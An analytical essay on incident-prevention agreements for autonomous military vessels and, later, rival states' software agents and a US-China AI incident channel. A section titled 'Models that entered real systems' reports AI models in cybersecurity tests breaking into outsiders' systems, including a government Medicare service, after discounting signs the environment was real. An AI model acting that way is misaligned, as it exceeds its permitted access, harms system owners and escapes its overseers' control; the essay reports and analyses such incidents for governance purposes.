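Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021. Their models included INCSEA and maritime prize law, a body of rules that European states developed from the twelfth century for capturing ships in wartime. Prize law specified which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to their cargo and crews. Governments needed such rules because a captain at sea could not ask for instructions, and neither can an autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link.

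The agreement Horowitz and Scharre describe would set rules for how autonomous craft behave. It might also provide for advance notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultations between the militaries and a hotline for incidents. It would not need to be legally binding. Ideally, its rules would be ones that a state would harm itself by breaking. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death, and a driver who switches to the wrong side of the road is likely to crash. Horowitz and Scharre offered these ideas for further study and did not endorse any particular measure.

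Lauren Kahn proposed another version of an autonomous incidents agreement in 2023. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity Founders Pledge, describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After a one-day expert workshop, one participant said that people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

Shugart's 2024 report for CNAS turned the idea into draft provisions for the United States and China, in three stages. The United States would first declare that it would apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, ideally together with other members of CUES such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then negotiate small amendments with China to bring uncrewed craft under the current agreements. A fuller agreement would come last. Under it, both sides would:

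- provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could reach uncrewed ones
- avoid blinding each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or disrupting their control links
- operate uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise danger to other aircraft
- keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft

Either state could suspend every rule except the nuclear one at any time and for as long as it liked. This makes the agreement easier to sign but much weaker in a crisis. Still, a state that suspended the rules and hit a rival's boat the next day would have a hard time calling the collision an accident.

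### Testing the rules in a wargame and on A and B

Shugart tested his provisions in a tabletop exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set in about 2030. In it, the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines.

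The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart gave three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway, so it would give up little. Adopting the rules would also let it set the terms of the debate and put pressure on China. And accidents would be less likely with at least one side behaving predictably, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes even on a road with reckless ones.

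Less encouragingly, Shugart reports in his own article that the exercise also suggested the rules might do little in a full crisis, because governments might want to use uncrewed craft for moves that would be too risky with people on board. Losing a few boats could show resolve without starting a war. He also warns that a unilateral American declaration might make China more suspicious of the whole project.

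The case for unilateral rules holds up well when applied to A and B. Suppose State A had a rule that its uncrewed craft, when giving way, turn at least 30 degrees before the range falls to 2 miles. Suppose State B had a rule that its craft, when standing on, postpone any planned turn while a crossing vessel is within 3 miles. Everything else stays the same, so if State B has no such rule, B still turns to port at 12 minutes.

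| Which state follows its rule | What changes | Closest approach (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | 0 (collision) |
| State B only | B holds its course; A still turns at 1 mile | 0.2 |
| State A only | A turns at 2 miles; B still turns to port three minutes later | 0.24 |
| Both | A turns at 2 miles; B holds its course | 0.4 |

Either rule alone prevents the collision. If State A's boat had turned three minutes sooner, it would have missed State B's by 0.24 nautical miles (about 450 metres), even if B had done nothing to avoid it. This result depends on the geometry of the encounter and assumes that B's boat was following a route. An operator steering it to hit A's boat could have corrected course after the turn.

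If both states had adopted the rules and broken them, the inquiry would also be simpler. State B could show from its radar that A was still on its original course at 2 miles, and nobody would need to argue about what "early" means for a small boat. State A could show that B turned when it should have held its course. Both governments would have accepted the standard before knowing which of them it would hurt, although the rules would not determine whether to split the blame 60 to 40 or 50 to 50.

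### What a rival can verify

CNAS recommends that agreements between states that distrust each other concentrate on what each can check. The table reproduces its division.

| Subject of a possible rule | Can a rival check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a craft is armed, and with what | Yes, for some craft | By looking at it |
| Position, speed, height and numbers of craft in view | Yes | Radar and cameras |
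| Everyday behaviour towards other craft | Yes | By comparing it with the agreed rules |
| Markings and lights | Yes | By looking |
| Voice warnings and broadcast position data | Yes | By comparing them with other sensors |
| Whether software or a remote operator is steering | Not readily | Both can produce the same movements |
| When a craft will use force in an emergency | Not readily | The answer is in its programming or its operators' training |
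| How a state will react to losing a craft | Not readily | Intentions are hidden and can change |
| Whether a state or a contractor is operating it | Not readily | Companies run some craft for navies |
| Which state owns it | Not readily | Manufacturers sell the same model to several countries |
| How many craft are in an area | Not readily | Many are small and hard to detect |
| Whether it carries nuclear weapons | Not readily | A rival normally cannot inspect it |

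The last seven rows include several things State A most wants to know about vessel B. Sealed logs could move some of them into the first group after a collision, since neutral experts could confirm who was steering and which settings the vessel was using. But the rules have to work without that information before a collision.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a rival can see what a craft does even if it can't read the code. A rule to turn by 2 miles applies equally to a program and to a person with a joystick, and State B can check compliance without knowing which was in control. Their reply largely answers critics who say that no agreement can regulate autonomy because nobody can measure it from outside.

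Even "everyday behaviour" is verifiable only with a good enough sensor. A's late turn, for example, would have been nearly invisible to B's camera. The agreement should therefore require manoeuvres large enough for a small boat's radar to measure, which is also the intent of Rule 8 of the collision regulations.

### Markings and signals

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that craft could show their degree of autonomy through paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Militaries already use comparable signals. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, and the opponent believes the signal because the missiles are visible. A light that signals autonomy offers no similar proof that the craft is autonomous.

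States would also have reasons to lie. State B might mark a remotely steered boat as autonomous to blame software for a ramming, or mark an autonomous boat as remotely steered so that rivals would treat its movements as deliberate. Accurate signals can also mislead. Operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding the automation in their own systems, and a foreign crew would know much less about them. If vessel A showed an "autonomous" light, the operator of a boat from State B might assume that vessel A had detected the boat and was about to turn.

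A signal about what a craft can do at that moment would be more useful. It might mean "this craft cannot answer radio calls", which a passing ship can test by calling it, or "this craft will hold its course for the next ten minutes", which anyone with radar can check. States have less to gain by faking signals that a rival can quickly expose.

Shugart's signal for a craft that is no longer under control is harder to design because the fault may also stop the craft from sending it. The craft should therefore send the signal automatically if it has received nothing from its operators for an agreed time and cannot navigate safely by itself. A lost radio link alone should not trigger the signal, because an autonomous craft may work well without one. The craft's owner should also warn the other navy directly.

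An owner has good reason not to signal that its boat is out of control, however, because rivals would then know that nobody can stop them from picking it up. China and Iran both cited danger to shipping when they seized American craft, and a distress signal would strengthen that excuse. The signal therefore needs to come with a rule against boarding or salvaging the other side's vessels without consent, like the one in the 2014 memorandum, and the rule must clearly cover uncrewed craft. Rivals could still push a drifting boat out of a shipping lane, but they would have to leave it there or return it unopened.

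A ban on blinding sensors would help assign fault. If State A dazzled the cameras of State B's vessel before that vessel turned into the path of State A's, State B could argue that State A caused the turn, and the vessel's sensors would normally have recorded the sudden loss of the image. Without the ban, State A could answer that no rule protected cameras. Navies will want to keep jamming and dazzling for wartime, so the ban is realistic only in peacetime, when blinding a boat that is trying to avoid a collision has little military use except as harassment.

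### Zones and hotlines

States could also keep autonomous craft out of places where an encounter would be especially dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes and areas where territorial claims overlap. A rival can check whether a craft it detects is inside a zone, but not whether others have entered undetected. The zones would also be hardest to agree on in the disputed water, where States A and B need them most, because State A would see keeping its boats out as giving up part of its claim.

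Shugart's version is easier to accept. The two militaries would define types of area where uncrewed craft must be unarmed, and either could announce such an area during a crisis. Both could keep patrolling. The agreement would reduce the danger of the next encounter, when each side's patrols might be ready to shoot, although it would not have prevented the collision between A and B.

A hotline between capitals could not have prevented the collision either. A and B were 15 minutes from impact when they came within sight of each other's lights, and less than seven minutes away when they first met the published crossing formula's definition of an encounter. An officer would have needed most of that time to find the right person to call. A direct radio channel between the boats' operators might have worked. The hotline would be more useful the next morning, when State B could use it to tell State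 A that it was keeping similar boats in port.

The United States and China have trouble using the links they have. CNAS reports that Chinese officials tend to treat military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour, so they may cut off contact when relations are worst. Shugart adds that Chinese officials may want American forces to feel at risk near China, since that could discourage patrols. By contrast, Cifrino argued in 1980 that bad Soviet behaviour made the yearly meeting more necessary.

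Chinese views are more varied than this suggests. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, published an article supporting confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited INCSEA as an example. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. A statement in November 2026 dealt with human control of military AI. Neither replaces rules of conduct, because a crisis line helps only if somebody answers it, and a commitment to human control would not specify when a patrol boat must turn.

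The best response to China's attitude is to rely as little as possible on calls that it can refuse to take. Steering rules and light signals work directly between vessels, even when the governments are not speaking. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar also need no inspectors, which matters to China. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think inspections benefit the stronger side and want trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments hope that verification will create trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements, so amending CUES is more promising than a new treaty with Washington alone.

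### Whether rivals would keep the rules

A state can break a voluntary rule whenever it wants. India and China had several agreements to limit tension on their Himalayan border, but from 2020 their soldiers fought deadly clashes there. The soldiers mostly used fists and clubs, in keeping with earlier agreements against firearms, so the rules probably saved lives even as relations collapsed. CNAS also warns that a government may feel entitled to retaliate more strongly if it catches its rival breaking an agreement than if there had been no agreement.

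A rule that State B might break on purpose is still useful because it would make an attack harder to disguise as routine, even though it would not prevent one. If B's craft normally postpone their turns near other vessels, a turn at one mile stands out and State A has grounds to demand an explanation. Without the rule, the same turn might be one of dozens that month.

Published rules could also help a rival to manipulate a boat. If State B knows that State A's boats always turn before another vessel comes within 2 miles, it can send cheap craft across their path from the starboard side and push them off their patrol route. CNAS notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed system just to observe its response, which reveals its programming or its operators' training. The collision regulations already make such manipulation possible, since any vessel approaching from the right can oblige A's boat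 to give way. To reveal less, the agreement should set only the latest acceptable point for a turn, so that A can vary when its boats turn. A ban on deliberately herding another craft, based on INCSEA's shadowing rule, would also make repeated approaches a breach in themselves.

Rules about force are more dangerous to publish. Horowitz and Scharre discuss a declaration that an autonomous ship will fire back if fired upon. If every state adopted it and no craft fired first, the result could be stable. But a craft that mistook a collision for an attack would automatically open fire, and a state that wanted an incident would know how to provoke one. State A and State B would do better to agree that an uncrewed craft may never fire because of a collision alone.

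*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement: A Recipe for Disaster* opposes any INCSEA between the two powers on political grounds. It argues that an agreement would give China's navy the standing of a global navy, which the Soviet navy already had. It also argues that Moscow and Washington shared an interest in free navigation, whereas American and Chinese views of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. The argument about status has little force now that both navies have signed up to CUES. The legal disagreement is real, but the Soviet Union also disagreed with the United States about passage through its waters, as the 1988 bumpings showed, and INCSEA survived. Rival states can therefore agree to keep their vessels half a mile apart while still disputing who owns the water.

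### What happened to the submarine rules

The strongest evidence against an autonomous incidents agreement comes from the First World War. Prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship, establish whether it could lawfully be captured, and provide for the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do this, which exposed it to attack, but it was highly effective if it stayed hidden and ignored the rules. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the incentive to break the rules was too strong and that the rules failed to adapt. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships without warning.

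Prize law failed because a submarine that obeyed it lost the advantage that made it worth having. Each rule for uncrewed craft can be judged by whether obeying it would have the same effect. Turning by 2 miles adds only a short detour for a patrol boat and also protects it from damage, so State A has good reason to comply. Showing lights matters little on an open patrol but greatly hinders a spying mission. A boat that must broadcast its position cannot stay hidden, and a navy that bought it for secret surveillance will switch the transmitter off. An agreement that required constant broadcasting would probably fail as prize law did.

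Submarines abandoned the rules during a war, when sinking merchant ships could affect who won, but State A and State B are at peace, and neither gains much by hitting the other's boat. In wartime they would probably drop the steering rules too, but they would no longer be trying to find out who caused a collision.

The negotiators of INCSEA avoided the submarine problem. The agreement covers submarines only on the surface, and at American insistence it has no rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. State A and State B could likewise begin with boats on the surface, where each can see what the other does. Their agreement would then leave out uncrewed underwater craft, although these are the hardest to identify and China has already seized one.

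## Whether the same approach fits software agents

A software agent is a program that pursues a task by sending messages, placing orders or running code, often on other people's computers. Most new ones run on large language models. Agents from rival states can interfere with each other even when neither state has sent a vessel to sea.

Suppose a port in a third country takes berth bookings online, and State A and State B each use an agent to book berths for their supply ships. One night both agents want the same slot. State A's agent answers every rival request with two of its own, and State B's answers every one with a single request. If B's agent opens with one request and each round of replies takes a second, the two agents together send

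2ⁿ⁺¹ requests in round *n*

The port's system can handle 100,000 requests a second, so it fails in the sixteenth second. The port stays closed for nine hours, and each government accuses the other of a cyberattack.

A's agent sends two replies to each message and B's agent sends one, so traffic doubles every round (2 × 1). Traffic would have stayed constant if A's agent had sent one reply instead of two, or if B's agent had answered only every second request. Either change would have kept the port open, just as a turn by either vessel would have prevented the collision. But no rule required either agent to limit its replies, and no single request was wrong.

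### Five conditions that hold at sea

The collision regulations work between strangers because five things are usually true of ships. They hold unevenly for agents.

| Condition | Vessels A and B | Port bookings | A stock exchange | A rival's private network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side can see the other | Mostly, by lights and radar | Only as requests | Only as orders, usually without names | Often not at all |
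| Both want to avoid contact | Yes, in peacetime | Both want the port open | No, since trading is contact | Not if one came to spy |
| Encounters fall into a few types | Yes | Yes, if the port defines them | Hard to list | No workable list |
| The flag is known | Often | If the port requires registration | Through the broker | Rarely |
| Outsiders can observe conduct | Yes | Yes, the port can | Yes, the exchange can | Partly, from the owner's logs |

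Right of way is the hardest part of the collision regulations to reproduce for software agents. A vessel can work out from another vessel's bearing and coloured light that it must keep clear, but agents have no equivalent signals. State A's agent may have waited longer or may be booking for a ship carrying food, and State B's agent can't tell either from a request. The port could impose an order, for example by making the later request wait. That would work, but only within the port's own system, and it would be closer to air traffic control than to the collision regulations.

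States also have less reason to avoid collisions between software agents than between boats. A collision damages both boats, so each navy has a selfish reason to obey the rules. A software agent that crashes can restart in seconds, and the victim of a break-in bears most of the damage. The approach fits the port better than most cases because the port's closure hurts both states.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These categories depend on what the agents, or the people behind them, were trying to achieve. An investigator would need to know those motives before choosing between miscoordination and conflict, whereas a lookout can see that two ships are crossing without knowing anyone's motives. The port's failure looks like miscoordination, but a state that wanted the port closed could have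 produced the same traffic.

A ship has one flag state, but State B's agent might use a model trained by an American company, run on rented servers in another country and take its instructions from a contractor. Each party controls only part of the agent. The agent's conduct is still legally attributable to State B if State B directed the contractor, but State A first has to find the contractor.

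Observation is the one condition that can hold better for software than at sea. Every request went through the port's computers, so the port has a single record of both agents' conduct, timed by one clock and owned by neither state. Stock exchanges keep similar records, but these don't always make the cause of an incident obvious. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, with automated trading heavily involved. US regulators had legal powers over the exchanges and trading firms, but still took nearly five months to publish their account, which economists later disputed.

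A collision at sea also has a place and an end, but investigators of an incident between software agents would have to decide where it stopped. The port's closure might delay ships bound for ten other ports, where more agents would start rebooking, and State A might be running hundreds of copies of the same agent elsewhere. Investigators who looked only at the first port would see two agents competing for a berth, but if they looked at all the ports, they might find that one state's agents had caused the same trouble everywhere.

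### Models that entered real systems

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outsiders' systems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all of which occurred during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar case (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and so did Google (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

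A fourth developer, OpenAI, said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

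Anthropic assessed its own models and judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The owner of an affected system could check part of this account against its own server logs, which should show when the model entered and what it accessed. Evidence that the model believed it was in a simulation could come only from the developer's records of the test, so the owner has to trust the developer much as State A would have to trust State B's fault log. Outsiders do sometimes discover such incidents themselves, and UK government testers reported a separate one involving a Claude model.

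Anthropic made its disclosures over nearly six weeks. That pace may be reasonable for informing the public, but a system's owner needs to know at once, while its staff are still deciding whether they are under attack. A developer's voluntary announcement sets no deadline for telling the owner.

Anthropic blames both a human mistake in configuring the test and reckless conduct by the models. The distinction matters for prevention, because correcting a network setting does not stop a model from ignoring signs that a target is real. It matters less for compensation, because the company made both the models and the test. A sensible standard, suggested by Rule 7 of the collision regulations, is that an agent unsure whether a system is real should assume that it is.

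Australia and the United States are allies. If the model had instead entered a Chinese ministry's system, Beijing would probably have suspected espionage, and an American explanation that the model was only taking a test would have sounded like State B's claim of a malfunction.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such cases. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry described the AI talks there as the first under the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and trade officials started this channel, whereas naval officers ran INCSEA.

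The leaders approved the plan during Xi Jinping's state visit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The White House expected the next round of the dialogue "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026".

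The choice of name could affect what the channel covers. EconoTimes reports that Bessent spoke of swift notice when a serious incident involves one country's "SI models". State A's booking agent might qualify, but the fixed thresholds that steered vessel A probably would not. A collision at sea fits better under the memorandum on military crisis communications that the two governments agreed to sign at the same summit, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

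On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. In September, Berkowitz (2026) had pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. In mid-November, EconoTimes found the same gaps, and no information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

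Some people in China want firm answers to these questions too. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations and reported that the November round was meant to take up specifics. The account said the two sides should define "major risk" and serious loss of control, then agree on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. It argued that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn from it how the risks develop.

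The November meeting produced little of this in public. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open. Neither government appears to have published a threshold, a contact point or a deadline since.

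### Judging the channel as a confidence-building measure

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the channel should be judged as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and could lower the risk of accidental escalation. In her view, it would be wrong to judge it as arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement.

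Her standard is right, but the channel still has to meet it. INCSEA was useful without inspectors because an officer could name the rule that a rival ship had broken. If neither side has defined an "incident", the person answering a call about one will find it much harder to tell which rule was broken.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body modelled partly on the two countries' 1998 maritime consultation agreement. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. This is good advice for keeping a dialogue going, but the 1998 agreement set no rules for encounters, and regular meetings about AI incidents could be just as inconclusive unless they produce a list of what counts as an incident.

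CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse of AI by criminals and other non-state actors, including AI-enabled cyber incidents. This is the easiest place to start because neither government has to admit anything, but it would help little in the port case, where both agents worked for governments.

The main obstacle to prompt notice is that it amounts to an admission. If State B reports that its agent entered State A's network by mistake, it admits an intrusion and reveals what the agent can do. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft between the US and China, which make such an admission even less attractive. The two governments should therefore agree that an alert does not count as an admission of liability, and that a state which hid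 an incident cannot later call it an accident without producing its records. The first alert could then be short, giving the time, the system affected, whether the agent is still running and whom to call.

No call would have saved the port, because it failed in sixteen seconds. But if State B had called an hour later to say it had switched off its agent, State A would have had less reason to retaliate overnight.

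### Which tools carry over

An identifier would serve some of the same purposes as a flag. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. It also considers how these measures could affect privacy and concentrate power in a few companies. However, anyone with their own copy of a model can run it without an identifier. For rival states, the identifier should reveal only who operates the agent, which state answers for it and how to reach someone who can stop it. It need not reveal the agent's task or which model it uses.

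Software agents used for spying will not carry an identifier. The port can, however, refuse bookings from any agent without a valid one, whereas nobody can bar an unidentified boat from the high seas. Identifiers will therefore work where someone controls access, such as at ports, exchanges and payment systems, and do very little inside networks that the agent was never allowed to enter. A digital signature would make an identifier hard to forge, though an intruder who stole State B's key could still send requests in State B's name.

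Preserving logs also works well for software agents, and the hashing and escrow arrangements for vessels could protect those logs. The port should keep its own record of every request, and each state should record its agent's instructions, model version and actions. Rerunning the agent will often prove less than rerunning a steering program, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time an inquiry begins.

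Agreed standards of care are the most promising part of the approach, provided that each covers a narrow activity. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would help with faults that testing can find. The port also needed a rule for agents in use. Network engineers already have such a rule, which is to wait longer after each refusal. An agent that waited one second after its first refusal, then doubled the wait each time, would send five requests in the first sixteen seconds and fifteen in nine hours. Anyone with the port's log could check whether the agent had complied.

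State A could get around the limit by running a thousand agents that each obeyed it. The limit should therefore apply to all of an operator's agents combined, and the port can enforce that only if the agents carry identifiers.

When an agent breaks such a rule, someone must be liable. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a human agent, may work poorly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. This is a reason to place liability on people who can change the software or switch it off. The operator should be liable first, because it chose the task and the port could trace it through an identifier. A small operator may have had no way to discover a flaw in a model it rented, so it should be able to recover its costs from the developer if the developer skipped an agreed test.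 A state should answer for the agents it operates or directs, as it does for its vessels.
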